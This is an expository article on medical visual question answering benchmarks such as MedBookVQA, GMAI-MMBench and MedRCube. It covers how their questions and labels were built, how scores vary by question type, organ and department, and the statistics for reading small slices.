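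A few modality questions are much harder. The team built a special set of images to ask about finer distinctions, such as whether an MRI image is T1- or T2-weighted. But this set has only 426 questions, about 2% of the modality questions, so a model could miss all of them with almost no effect on its score.

Possible overlap between training and test data is another reason for caution. Sage-Med-Preview was trained on more than 200 public medical datasets, among other sources, and OmniMedVQA takes its images from similar datasets, 42 of which are fully open. Even if the developers removed every test image, the model may have trained on other images from the same datasets with the same labels, and could have learned what each dataset typically looks like and which labels go with it. *Sage-Med* warns that public test data may overlap with training data, and that medical benchmarks contain wrong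 reference answers and questions that a model can answer without the image.

Results for other models suggest that OmniMedVQA scores reflect something more specific than a general ability to read medical images. GMAI-VL, a medical model with 7 billion parameters, scored 94.03% on OmniMedVQA but 58.54% on VQA-RAD, which uses questions that clinical trainees wrote. LLaVA-OneVision, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 74.41% and 68.07%. GMAI-VL led by about 20 points on one benchmark and trailed by almost 10 on the other, which would be surprising if both measured the same ability. The benchmarks differ in both format and content, so this comparison can't show whether the cause is familiar datasets, easy answer options or the way the model has to answer.

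The Shanghai team also tested Sage-Med-Preview on hospital data kept out of the training data. The model identified the disease in 70.70% of cases from photographs of the retina, 41.40% from images of the ear, and 40.00% from several MRI images of a brain tumour. These tasks may well be harder than OmniMedVQA's disease questions, since the best of twelve other models reached only 27.95% on the ear images. The drop from 95.54% therefore doesn't measure contamination, but it does show that a model can score nearly full marks on OmniMedVQA and still make frequent errors in diagnosis. When scores are this high, the benchmark is useful mainly for identifying models with serious gaps.

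### From 8,090 books to 5,000 questions

MedBookVQA is a better source for comparing the five question types because it has equal numbers of each, and every question has four options. Yip and colleagues searched the Directory of Open Access Books with medical keywords and downloaded 8,090 books. Layout software then separated the pages into text and images and matched the images with their captions.

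Most of the images were charts, diagrams or logos. The team had a vision-language model classify each figure twice, with and without its caption, and kept those it labeled as real medical images at least once. They then dropped any figure whose caption and accompanying sentences totaled fewer than five words. The table shows what happened to the remaining material between this step and the finished benchmark.

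| Stage | What remained | How the team selected it |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the books | 333,920 images | Layout software |
| Real medical images | 43,556 images | A vision-language model |
| Images with usable text | 36,820 figure-text pairs | Rules about captions, figure names and length |
| Sample of generated questions | 10,000 questions | Random draw |
| Suitable questions | 7,935 questions | A vision-language model |
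| Questions that need the image | 7,580 questions | A language model |
| Questions that passed a manual check | 6,971 questions | People |
| Final benchmark | 5,000 questions | Random draw of 1,000 per type |

To filter out questions that don't need the image, the team gave the language model DeepSeek-R1 each question with its options and asked whether the question could be answered with the information given. They didn't ask the model to choose an answer. The filter removed only 4.5% of the questions and probably left in many that a model can guess without the image.

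Suppose a question asks which disease a child's chest X-ray shows, and the options are pneumonia, asbestosis, mesothelioma and silicosis. A model with some medical knowledge would choose pneumonia without seeing the X-ray and almost always be right, because the other three diseases typically follow years of exposure to dust or asbestos. DeepSeek-R1 could still reasonably call the question unanswerable, because nobody can be sure without the X-ray. A stricter filter would make a model answer each question several times without the image, with the options in a different order each time. A model guessing blindly would get four out of four right only 0.4% of the time, so a question it always answers correctly is probably guessable.

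The way the benchmark was built could favour some models. InternVL2.5-78B generated the questions and answers and was later tested on them. It had the captions only when generating the answers, so it could not simply reproduce those answers in the test, but any systematic errors it makes might have entered the answer key. It scored 69.26%, below several models of similar size, so there is no sign of a large advantage. The books are also free to download, so some models may have seen the figures with their captions during training.

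### Which type was worst for which models

Yip and colleagues tested 44 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, now has successors, so the absolute scores are out of date. The table lists some of the models in order of overall accuracy, and its last row gives the average over all 44.

| Model | All | Modality | Anatomy | Symptom | Procedure | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
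| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.2% | 95.6% | 82.8% | 77.1% | 77.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 94.6% | 77.0% | 72.5% | 74.5% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 93.2% | 74.2% | 69.6% | 70.6% | 67.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 72.9% | 90.3% | 69.0% | 71.9% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 72.9% | 89.3% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 72.1% | 63.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 69.3% | 89.8% | 67.9% | 66.4% | 65.3% | 56.9% |
| HealthGPT-L14 (medical) | 68.6% | 85.0% | 66.0% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 63.0% |
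| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.7% | 88.6% | 67.1% | 64.5% | 63.4% | 55.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B (medical) | 66.1% | 89.7% | 69.1% | 59.4% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| HealthGPT-M3 (medical) | 64.5% | 80.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 57.2% | 59.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.1% | 86.0% | 65.0% | 60.4% | 56.5% | 52.4% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical) | 62.8% | 88.4% | 67.3% | 53.9% | 51.0% | 53.5% |
| InternVL3-1B | 49.3% | 72.9% | 56.7% | 41.5% | 39.0% | 36.3% |
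| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 34.9% | 52.5% | 36.6% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 29.0% |
| Average of all 44 models | 62.8% | 83.8% | 64.0% | 57.4% | 56.5% | 52.1% |

All 44 models scored highest on modality questions, and 42 scored second highest on anatomy. The other two, InternVL3-78B and LLaVA-OV-72B, scored slightly higher on symptoms and procedures than on anatomy. Disease questions had the lowest scores for 38 models. Two DeepSeek-VL2 models and the smallest LLaVA-OV model scored lowest on symptoms, while InternVL2.5-8B, HealthGPT-M3 and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B scored lowest on procedures.

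The gap between the scores on the best and worst question types was 22.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.6 points for InternVL3-8B. Weaker models don't always have wider gaps. DeepSeek-VL2-Small was close to chance on three types, which left less room for differences between them.

With 1,000 questions per type, some of these differences are too small to interpret. When a model scores around 70% on two types, a difference of less than about four points could easily be due to the random choice of questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores of 77.1% on symptoms and 77.8% on procedures are effectively the same. Of the 38 models that scored lowest on disease questions, 14 scored less than four points higher on their next-lowest type.

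All 38 models scored lowest on disease questions, so the result is not a quirk of one model. But it doesn't show that diagnosis is a weaker skill, because every model answered the same 1,000 disease questions. If those questions were unusually hard, or if many of their answer keys were wrong, all the models would have scored lower.

Yip and colleagues write that Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved by 2.78% when it reasoned before answering, but their table shows a slightly lower score with reasoning (67.50%) than without it (67.72%). With reasoning, the model scored about two points higher on disease questions and two and a half points lower on procedure questions, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

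### Describing an abnormality and finding it

OmniMedVQA has no separate type for symptom questions, so MedBookVQA is more informative here. Its average for symptom questions is 57.4%, five points above the average for disease, which fits the idea that naming a finding is easier than explaining it. But a single score can't show whether models have more trouble describing an abnormality or locating it.

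Some tests measure position directly by asking the model to draw a box around the abnormality. The usual score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the boxes don't overlap. Two boxes of equal size that overlap by half score one third, because they share half a box and cover one and a half boxes in total.

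In one of the hospital tests in *Sage-Med*, models drew boxes around pneumonia on chest X-rays, and a box was correct if it scored above 0.3. Sage-Med-Preview succeeded in 61.41% of cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 52.17%, while the medical models in the Hulu-Med and ClinFusion families reached at most 30.43%. On MedSG-Bench, where models draw boxes in series of medical images and need a score of at least 0.5, GPT-6.2 Sol reached 64.25%, but the average of 68 models was 5.56%. GMAI-VL scored 94.03% on OmniMedVQA but below 1% on MedSG-Bench.

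Poor visual perception alone can't explain a score below 1% on tests that ask a model to draw a box around an abnormality. The model has to write four coordinates in the right format, and many models have had little training in this. A model might correctly describe a shadow as being in the lower right lung and still fail the test. A high score is good evidence that the model has found the abnormality, but a low score could reflect either a failure to find it or trouble writing the coordinates.

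### Procedures and surgical images

The most detailed study of surgical images, *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Surgical Data* (Mayer, Rädsch and colleagues, 2025), tested ordinary vision separately from surgical knowledge. It began with questions that need no medical training, based on frames from 30 videos of keyhole bowel operations in which earlier researchers had outlined every instrument. A program used the outlines to establish facts, such as how many instruments were in view or which one was larger, and turned these into 167,384 questions. People answered about a tenth of them for comparison.

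Six leading models of the time did about as well on questions about these surgical frames as on similar questions about everyday images, and much worse than people on both. Surgical images are unusual inputs for a model's image encoder, but this did not seem to hurt the models at counting or locating objects. So if a model fails at surgical questions, the unusual images are probably not the main reason.

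The researchers next used three existing datasets with harder questions. One covers gallbladder removal and has questions at three levels of difficulty. Another consists of images from inside the stomach and bowel. In the hardest task, the model must judge whether a frame meets the criteria for the "critical view of safety", a check surgeons make before cutting the gallbladder's duct and artery, so that they don't cut the wrong structure.

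For these tests, Mayer and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient instead of accuracy. For a yes/no question, it combines the counts of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The coefficient is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance. It is preferable to accuracy because most frames may not meet safety criteria. If 90% of the correct answers were "no", a model that always said "no" would have an accuracy of 90%, but its coefficient would be 0 by convention.

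Performance fell as the questions became harder, and every model did only slightly better than chance on the hardest gallbladder questions and the safety check. Mayer and colleagues conclude that models do much worse when a task requires medical knowledge. The safety check supports this, but the gallbladder questions are weaker evidence because their difficulty levels reflect how many relations between objects the model has to combine. A model with all the necessary surgical knowledge could still fail the hardest ones by reasoning poorly about the scene.

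GPT-4o, which was also tested in this study, scored 70.6% on MedBookVQA's procedure questions. The two results are compatible because those questions include simple object recognition as well as surgical steps. The 70.6% score is therefore not evidence that GPT-4o could follow an operation or assess whether it was safe to cut.

Mayer and colleagues compared three sizes of Mini-InternVL, a general-purpose model, with versions that had received additional medical training. The medical versions did worse on all the advanced surgical tasks. They suggest that the medical training data contained little surgery. The same explanation would also fit the MedBookVQA results, where two of the four medical models not built for reasoning scored lowest on procedure questions, compared with only one of the 29 open general-purpose models.

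More recent results are better, though they cover a narrower task. *Sage-Med* includes a hospital test in which models mark the area the surgeon is concentrating on in a frame from a keyhole operation. The paper reports that Sage-Med-Preview placed an acceptable box in 78.85% of frames, with the threshold again at 0.3. GPT-5.4 was the best of the twelve other models at 58.90%, while Hulu-Med-30B-A3B reached 42.90% and ClinFusion-8B 38.35%. A medical model can therefore do well on surgical images, which the Shanghai team attributes to training in drawing boxes. However, the instruments usually point to where the surgeon is working, so a model could find that area without knowing which step is under way or what should come next.

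### Weak skill or hard questions

A gap between two types can mean that the model has less of one skill or that one set of questions is harder. A standard model from test theory shows why accuracy alone can't separate these explanations. With four options, it gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1/4 + 3/4 × 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the skill of the model that takes the test and b is the difficulty of the question. Suppose, as a simplification, that all questions of one type are equally hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 95.6% on modality then implies that θ − b is about 2.8, and its 72.9% on disease implies about 0.6. The scores determine only these differences. The model might have equal skill at both with disease questions that are 2.2 units harder, or equal difficulty with a skill that is 2.2 units lower, or anything in between.

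Difficulty probably differs between the question types in MedBookVQA. Each of its 5,000 questions uses a different image, so comparing two types also means comparing two sets of images. The rules for wrong options also differ. Anatomy questions could not use visible structures as wrong options, which prevents ambiguity but also removes the hardest questions, those that require telling a structure from its neighbour. Disease questions had no comparable restriction, so their wrong options could be conditions that look almost the same.

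The answer keys may also be more accurate for some question types than for others. The people who checked the questions could verify a modality by looking at the figure, but not always a diagnosis. If 10% of the disease keys were wrong and all the modality keys were right, a model that answered every question correctly would score about ten points lower on disease than on modality.

Neither OmniMedVQA's nor MedBookVQA's table of scores includes doctors. Their scores on the same questions would help readers interpret a model's gaps between question types. If radiologists scored 98% on modality and 75% on disease, for example, a similar gap in a model would need no special explanation. But this would only compare the model with doctors, who may also be better at recognising an MRI scan than at diagnosing from one image.

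Comparing two models on the same questions avoids much of the problem, because the difficulty is the same for both. InternVL2.5-78B beat the medical model HealthGPT-L14 by 0.8 to 4.8 points on modality, anatomy, symptom and procedure questions, but HealthGPT-L14 led by 6.1 points on disease questions. Harder disease questions would lower both scores but would not by themselves put the generally weaker model ahead.

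## Labels by anatomy, modality and department, and what they show about errors

A low score on disease questions could come from one kind of image, such as retinal photographs, or from all of them. To find out which, benchmark designers add more labels to each question and calculate accuracy for each label. Questions that share a label form a slice, such as all questions on ultrasound images. Labels can also form a tree from broad to narrow, so an evaluator who finds that a model does poorly on questions about the digestive system can check whether the problem is specific to the liver.

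### Building a label tree

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2024) built *GMAI-MMBench*, a benchmark of about 26,000 questions, for this purpose. The published version covers 284 datasets, 38 modalities, 18 clinical tasks and 18 hospital departments. The item counts and 2024 scores below come from an earlier version, which had one more dataset and one more modality.

The datasets' labels often used different names for the same thing, so the team standardised them with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a vocabulary for indexing medical literature. They spelled out abbreviations and merged "lung nodule" with "pulmonary nodule". They also merged "left kidney" and "right kidney" into "kidney", so results grouped by these labels cannot show whether a model confuses left and right.

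Biomedical engineering students then assigned each label to a task and to a department from the Mayo Clinic's list. Three people tagged each label, and a vote settled the result. Because they tagged labels and not individual images, the vote on "pulmonary nodule" determined the department of every image with that label. This saves a lot of work, but if the vote gives the wrong result, every image with that label is misclassified.

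In an example from Chen and colleagues, a user of the tree selects the ophthalmology department and then fundus photography, and gets a list of keywords such as "advanced glaucoma" and "diabetic retinopathy". The system retrieves the questions whose correct answers match those keywords. If the user also selects the disease diagnosis task, only keywords that appear under both headings remain.

If a user narrows the selection to questions whose correct answer is "advanced glaucoma", a model that gives that answer for every eye would score 100%. The selection also has to include healthy eyes and other diseases to reveal false alarms.

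Every question in GMAI-MMBench states the modality, for example "This is a CT image". The benchmark therefore has modality labels but doesn't test whether a model can recognise a modality. A low score on its ultrasound slice means the model had trouble with the content of the ultrasound images or with the questions about them.

Yip and colleagues followed this example when they labelled MedBookVQA. Their anatomy tree has four levels (system, subsystem, body part and organ), with 125 labels at the most detailed level. The eye, for instance, is one of the sensory organs, which belong to the nervous system. The modality and department trees have two levels each, with 42 and 31 labels at the more detailed level.

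*MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) uses separate fields instead of a single tree. It draws on 410 datasets and divides 11 modalities into 35 submodalities, such as phase contrast microscopy. Each image has up to 13 fields, including the stain, the specimen type and the institution that took the image. The institution field is useful because a model may do worse on images from a certain hospital or scanner, which anatomy and modality labels would not show.

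### Scores by task in GMAI-MMBench

GPT-4o scored 54% on the test set, the highest of the 50 models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2024. The table shows its scores on ten of the 18 tasks. The item counts cover both the test set and a smaller validation set.

| Task | Items | Random guessing | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous tissue | 240 | 24.8% | 75.3% |
| Organs of the head and neck | 780 | 22.9% | 69.5% |
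| Disease diagnosis | 11,727 | 26.7% | 61.5% |
| Cell recognition | 676 | 22.7% | 49.0% |
| Image quality | 300 | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| Surgical workflow | 420 | 23.7% | 39.4% |
| Attributes | 975 | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| Severity grading | 1,772 | 32.4% | 33.9% |
| Surgical instruments | 1,406 | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| Surgeon's actions | 635 | 24.2% | 22.9% |

GPT-4o scored 54% overall on GMAI-MMBench, but it did no better than guessing on questions about a surgeon's actions and hardly better on those about attributes and severity. Disease diagnosis was one of its better tasks, whereas in MedBookVQA it was the worst question type for most models. The two benchmarks differ in how their wrong options are chosen. In GMAI-MMBench, the wrong options for whole-image questions come from the other labels in the same dataset, so a dataset with two labels gives a question with only two options. Having fewer options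 may make some of its disease questions easier.

Disease diagnosis makes up 45% of the items, so it dominates the total score. GPT-4o's task scores average about 54% when weighted by number of items, which matches the reported total, but 49% when all 18 tasks count equally.

*Sage-Med* reports that Sage-Med-Preview had reached 71.26% on the same test set by November 2026. This total doesn't show which tasks improved. A model could reach it by scoring about 98% on disease diagnosis and only matching GPT-4o on every other task. That is unlikely, but ruling it out requires scores for each task.

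MMBU is a harder test of this kind than GMAI-MMBench. On about 25,000 MMBU items, D'Cunha and colleagues found that the best of eight recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 45.3% across eight task formats. In four of those formats, the model must write an answer or draw a box without being given options, so this score is not comparable with the 71%.

### Weak slices in MedBookVQA

Yip and colleagues compared the best models of each kind on labels with more than 200 questions. All of these models were weak on questions about skin, eyes, endoscopy and histopathology (the study of stained tissue under a microscope). By department, most did well in radiology, cardiology and neurology, and worse in pathology, plastic surgery, gastroenterology and neurosurgery.

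The eye result shows why it helps to check scores at the finer levels of the label tree. At the level of body systems, scores were weak for the skin, respiratory and digestive systems but not for the nervous system, which includes the eye. Better scores on brain images probably raised the nervous system's average and hid the weak eye results.

Many of the weak slices also overlap. The histopathology and pathology department slices must share many of their questions, and so must the endoscopy, digestive system and gastroenterology slices. The paper names eleven weak systems, organs, modalities and departments, but these may come from only four or five groups of images.

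The most useful slice result is that HuatuoGPT-Vision-34B, a medical model, did unusually badly on ordinary photographs of the body and on plastic surgery. Yip and colleagues suggest that its training data, which came from journal articles, contained few such photographs. They did not test this, but it would be easy to do so by adding photographs to the training data and checking whether the score on photographs rises more than the scores on other slices. Few of the other slice results lead to such a specific prediction.

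### Tracing a low score to its items

The table shows an invented example for a benchmark of 2,000 four-option questions. The evaluator starts with the total, moves down the anatomy tree, and then adds a modality label and a question type.

| Step | Slice | Items | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Everything | 2,000 | 1,400 | 70% |
| System | Nervous system | 500 | 340 | 68% |
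| Subsystem | Sensory organs | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| Organ | Eye | 200 | 116 | 58% |
| Add modality | Eye, fundus photographs | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Add question type | Disease questions on those photographs | 80 | 28 | 35% |

Scores at the system level barely show the weakness. The model correctly answered 56 of the 80 questions (70%) on other eye images, such as ordinary photographs, and 32 of the 40 other questions (80%) on fundus photographs. The weakness is therefore specific to disease questions on fundus photographs, and doesn't extend to all eye images or all questions on fundus photographs. Bao and colleagues organised MedRCube around combinations of this kind.

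The last step is to read the 52 wrong answers. Suppose that in 34 of them the model named a neighbouring stage of diabetic retinopathy, and in the other 18 it gave no usable answer. The 34 suggest a problem with grading, which more images of each stage might help correct. The other 18 may be due to a problem that isn't specific to eye images.

Unusable answers occur on a large scale. In Chen and colleagues' 2024 results, Gemini 1.5 scored 2.3% on counting, where random guessing scored 24.1%, and Claude 3 Opus scored 1.6% on attributes, where guessing scored 38.2%. The evaluation counted refusals and unreadable answers as errors, which most likely explains why these scores were so far below chance. Someone who saw only the counting score might have concluded that Gemini 1.5 needed more training in counting cells.

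Chen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of error: misunderstanding the question, misperceiving the image, lacking knowledge, giving an irrelevant response and refusing to answer. In one example, a model mistook a marked oesophagus for the spine next to it, which they class as a perceptual error. In another, a model mistook a stained white blood cell for tuberculosis bacteria and also named the wrong stain. They class this as a lack of knowledge, but the model may equally have misperceived the cell. Reading the items can therefore narrow down the possible causes of an error, but it doesn't always identify which one is responsible.

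An evaluator who picks the lowest-scoring slice at every step tends to pick slices that scored low partly by chance. The 35% in the example is therefore probably a little lower than the model's real accuracy on disease questions about fundus photographs. A sensible check is to test the model again on new questions of this kind.

### How much a small slice can show

If the items in a slice are a random sample of similar questions, the margin of error around its accuracy is roughly

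95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of items. At an accuracy of 70%, the margin is about 3 points with 1,000 items, 6 points with 200, and 18 points with 25. In the last case, the model's accuracy on such questions could plausibly be anywhere between 52% and 88%.

MedBookVQA has 5,000 questions, an average of only 40 for each of its 125 detailed anatomy labels. A score on 40 questions has a margin of error of about 14 points, so Yip and colleagues were right to compare only labels with more than 200 questions. Even with 200 questions per label, the difference between two scores near 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points, because both scores are uncertain. The paper reports no error bars.

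Two of the question categories in *LiteMedCoT-VL* have only 25 and 18 items. *LiteMedCoT-VL* reports that the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL scored 55.6% on the 18 counting questions and the 4-billion version scored 44.4%. This 11-point gap is a difference of only two questions, since the smaller model got 10 right and the larger one 8.

Comparing more slices makes large chance differences more likely. Suppose a model's real accuracy is exactly 70% on each of 20 slices of 200 items. By chance alone, the lowest slice will score about 64% on average and the highest about 76%. It would be wrong to report the lowest as the model's "weakest organ", because the model is equally accurate on all of them. To reduce such false findings, an evaluator comparing 20 slices can require a difference from the expected score of about three standard errors instead of two, which is about 10 points for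 a slice of 200.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but those in GMAI-MMBench are not. Chen and colleagues chose up to 30 images for each correct answer. The infectious diseases department has 180 items but only six different labels, so a model that cannot recognise one of those six conditions could get 30 items wrong, lowering its score for the department by about 17 percentage points.

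The usual adjustment divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation between results within a group. If r were 0.3, the 180 items would be equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the margin would be about 20 points instead of 6. This value of r is a guess, but an evaluator can avoid guessing by resampling whole groups, such as labels or source datasets, instead of single items.

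D'Cunha and colleagues give confidence intervals for their main results, but they resampled items individually, so these intervals may be too narrow. Scores in MMBU were generally lower for electron microscopy than for MRI or light microscopy, and lower for OCT angiography, which maps the blood vessels of the retina, than for near-infrared imaging. D'Cunha and colleagues warn against concluding that models do worse on rare kinds of image without first considering the size of each category and the uncertainty of its score.

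### Slices with different mixes of questions

Accuracy on a large slice can also mislead if the slice contains a different mix of questions from the others. Suppose a model gets 95% of modality questions and 70% of disease questions right, whatever the organ. If 80% of the questions for one organ are about modality and 20% are about disease, the model scores 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90% on that organ. If the proportions are reversed for another organ, it scores 75%. The scores differ by 15 points even though the organ has no effect on the model's accuracy on either type of question.

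The simplest correction is to calculate accuracy for each question type within the slice and then combine the results with the same weights for every organ:

corrected slice score = Σ (weight of type t) × (accuracy on type t within the slice)

With equal weights, both organs score 82.5%, but the scores are less precise. If the first slice has 100 items, only 20 are disease questions, yet they now determine half the score. The margin of error rises from about 6 points to about 10.

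When a slice has too few questions of some types to compare each type separately, the evaluator can calculate the slice's expected score if the model did as well on each type as it does across the whole benchmark, and compare that with the actual score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 77.1% on MedBookVQA's symptom questions and 72.9% on its disease questions. A slice split equally between those two types would have an expected score of 75%, so an actual score of 75% would not indicate a weakness, even though it is six points below the model's total of 81%. For a slice split equally between modality and anatomy questions, the expected score is 89%.

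This could matter for the skin result. People are unlikely to write a question about imaging technique for a photograph of a rash, so the skin slice may contain few of the easiest questions. Yip and colleagues do not correct their slice results for question type, so some of the weakness on skin may come from the mix of question types.

Some questions in GMAI-MMBench are about the whole image, and others are about a region marked with a box, an outline or a coloured mask. Chen and colleagues found that models did worst with boxes and concluded that models are sensitive to this kind of marking. But the 1,715 box questions come from only eight datasets, and almost half are about surgery, with 635 from a dataset of surgeons' actions and 210 from one on the location of surgical tools. GPT-4o scored at about chance level on surgeons' actions, so the low scores with boxes may reflect the difficulty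 of surgical questions.

The comparison between outlines and masks is much fairer, because both have the same number of items and labels, which suggests the team marked the same images in both ways. Models did slightly better with outlines. A fair test of boxes would require drawing them around the same organs and lesions.

Scores may not be comparable even when the images are identical. D'Cunha and colleagues wrote new questions for images from GMAI-MMBench, naming details such as the type of specimen, the modality and the body part but avoiding disease names. They then compared each model's accuracy on the old and new questions, and some models gained more than others. They point out that, because the images are the same, the comparison reflects the wording of the questions and the scoring method. A score on "ultrasound" or "liver" therefore depends on the questions as well as the images,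 and the same models may rank differently on another benchmark's liver subset.

### Who or what assigns the labels

All of this depends on correct labels. In MedBookVQA, the vision-language model Qwen-VL-72B assigned them. For modality, it received the image and its description. For anatomy and department, it also received the question and the correct answer, and had to choose the label most relevant to them.

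This makes sense for an image that shows several organs, but it means that the label can depend on the answer. For a photograph of a growth on the nose, the label might be dermatology if the question asks which disease it shows, and plastic surgery if it asks how surgeons closed the wound after removing the growth. Differences between departments therefore partly repeat the differences between question types.

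Keywords are cheaper and easier to check, but they can badly mislabel questions. In *LiteMedCoT-VL*, for example, the word "technique" is on the keyword lists for both modality and procedure. "Which imaging technique produced this picture?" therefore counts as a procedure question, although it isn't about an operation or treatment.

*LiteMedCoT-VL* reports that its final model scored 82.1% on procedure questions, higher than in any other category. In MedBookVQA, procedure questions were among the harder ones. Easy questions about imaging techniques may explain the difference. Checking this would require reading the 151 procedure questions, which would take an hour or two.

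A third approach, used for the Korean licensing examination benchmark KorMedMCQA-V, combines agreement between models with review by clinicians. The disagreement rate was 10.8%. For MMBU, people did all the checking. Four annotators compared the details of each candidate dataset with its original description, and three experts later reviewed the standardised datasets and question templates. The eight annotators included a surgeon with 12 years of experience, a clinical pathologist with 10, and several informatics specialists with one to five.

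A small error rate in labelling can badly distort the results for a rare label. Suppose that 100 of 5,000 items concern the skin, and that the labeller finds 90 of them but also puts 1% of the other 4,900 items, or 49, into the skin slice. More than a third of the slice then has nothing to do with skin. If the model's accuracy is 50% on skin and 80% on everything else, its accuracy on the slice will be about 61%, and a gap of 30 points will look like one of 19. Random labelling errors like these usually hide a weakness, but errors that depend on the question, as with "technique", can also create the appearance of one that doesn't exist.

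The percentage of labels on which two people agree is not a good measure of reliability by itself. If both put 80% of the images under "radiology" and the rest under "other", they would agree on 68% even if they labelled at random (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the same way that the formula for guessing corrects accuracy:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

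With 90% agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.69. For a rare label, an even better method is to have a doctor check separate samples of items from inside and outside the slice.

Standard vocabularies such as MeSH, or RadLex in radiology, give each thing one standard name, so that "lung nodule" and "pulmonary nodule" don't become two subsets. This also makes it possible to combine subsets from several benchmarks, which would help with small samples. But labellers still have to decide which term fits an image, and two who both use RadLex correctly can disagree on whether a shadow is a nodule.

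### Whether departments add anything

Department labels often duplicate anatomy or modality labels. In GMAI-MMBench, all 1,104 dermatology items come from a single modality, so the department label adds nothing to the modality label. In MedBookVQA, much of the pathology department probably overlaps with the histopathology modality in the same way.

Some departments group items that no single organ or modality label would bring together. Medical oncology in GMAI-MMBench, for example, covers 20 modalities and 51 labels. Other boundaries between departments are close to arbitrary. An image of an injured knee could reasonably go under either orthopaedic surgery, which has 2,181 items in the benchmark, or sports medicine, which has 2,069.

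Department scores can also repeat what the task scores already show. GPT-4o's lowest department score was 35.1%, in general surgery. That department has 2,685 items. The three surgical tasks have 2,461 items in total, and GPT-4o's scores on them range from 22.9% to 39.4%. Chen and colleagues do not show how many items the two groups share. If the overlap is large, the low score in general surgery and the low scores on recognising instruments and actions are the same finding.

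Neurosurgery is the clearest example of why department scores should not be read as measures of medical expertise. In GMAI-MMBench, it was one of the two highest-scoring departments. GPT-4o scored 91.6% on its questions, and even MMAlaya scored 83.6%, despite an overall score of only 32.3%. But in MedBookVQA, neurosurgery was one of the lower-scoring departments.

The likely reason is that the two slices contain very different questions. GMAI-MMBench's neurosurgery department has 330 items with nine different labels. PitVis, one of the benchmark's source datasets, consists of video frames from operations on the pituitary gland, at the base of the brain. It supplied 360 items, so at least some of them must be under another department, and a high score on the neurosurgery slice is not evidence that a model understands brain surgery.

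Departments are still a convenient way for a hospital to choose test questions. An eye clinic comparing models can start with the ophthalmology questions, which are more useful to it than a total score that includes blood cells and bowel operations. It would have to check that these questions contain the kinds of images and decisions it handles.

Department labels would have to pass a stricter test to be useful for explaining errors. An evaluator could fit a statistical model that predicts whether an answer is correct from the anatomy, modality and question type, then add the department and see whether predictions improve on items not used for fitting. If they don't, the department is useful for organizing results but doesn't help explain errors. The published scores for GMAI-MMBench and MedBookVQA can't be used for this test because they are reported separately for each kind of label, but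 anyone with a model's answers to the individual items could run it in an afternoon.

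## Whether the skills rise and fall together across models

The same models should lead on modality, anatomy, symptom and disease questions if all four kinds test the same skill, but the leaders may differ if each kind tests a separate skill. Rankings depend less than average scores on how hard the questions are.

### MedRCube's eight tasks

MedRCube, which Bao and colleagues published in April 2026, suits this comparison because it covers many models and tasks. Its 7,626 items come from 36 datasets and span five anatomical regions (brain, heart, breast, chest and lungs), four modalities (X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound) and eight tasks at three levels.

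The team kept the images and annotations from those datasets but wrote new questions. They took the slice with the largest annotated area from each three-dimensional scan that had annotations. If a dataset had outlines or boxes, they drew them on the image in red. These marked items test a model's ability to recognise an abnormality more than its ability to find one.

The table gives results for five of the 33 models and the average of all 33. The item counts follow from the published percentages and add up to 7,626.

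| Task | Items | Random guessing | Average of 33 | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5.1 | InternVL3.5-38B | Lingshu-7B (medical) | Hulu-Med-4B (medical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modality | 1,032 | 24.2% | 77.8% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 87.0% | 91.4% | 79.6% |
| View or plane | 300 | 23.7% | 43.9% | 71.3% | 61.0% | 58.0% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
| Protocol | 700 | 24.6% | 29.3% | 37.9% | 33.7% | 31.4% | 30.6% | 31.6% |
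| Organ | 1,067 | 24.4% | 66.6% | 84.3% | 74.7% | 74.9% | 82.3% | 63.7% |
| Locating a region | 1,000 | 23.0% | 41.2% | 45.3% | 35.2% | 55.9% | 42.4% | 30.8% |
| Disease | 2,445 | 28.6% | 44.2% | 57.9% | 52.8% | 59.4% | 65.7% | 44.6% |
| Abnormality | 514 | 21.4% | 26.7% | 42.0% | 21.8% | 21.2% | 26.3% | 43.8% |
| Severity | 568 | 28.5% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 36.1% | 41.4% |

Gemini-3-Pro scored 83.5% on modality questions, 37.9% on protocol questions and 57.9% on disease questions. Corrected for guessing, the protocol score falls to 18% and the disease score to 41%. So a question from the lowest level, such as protocol, can be much harder for a model than a question about disease.

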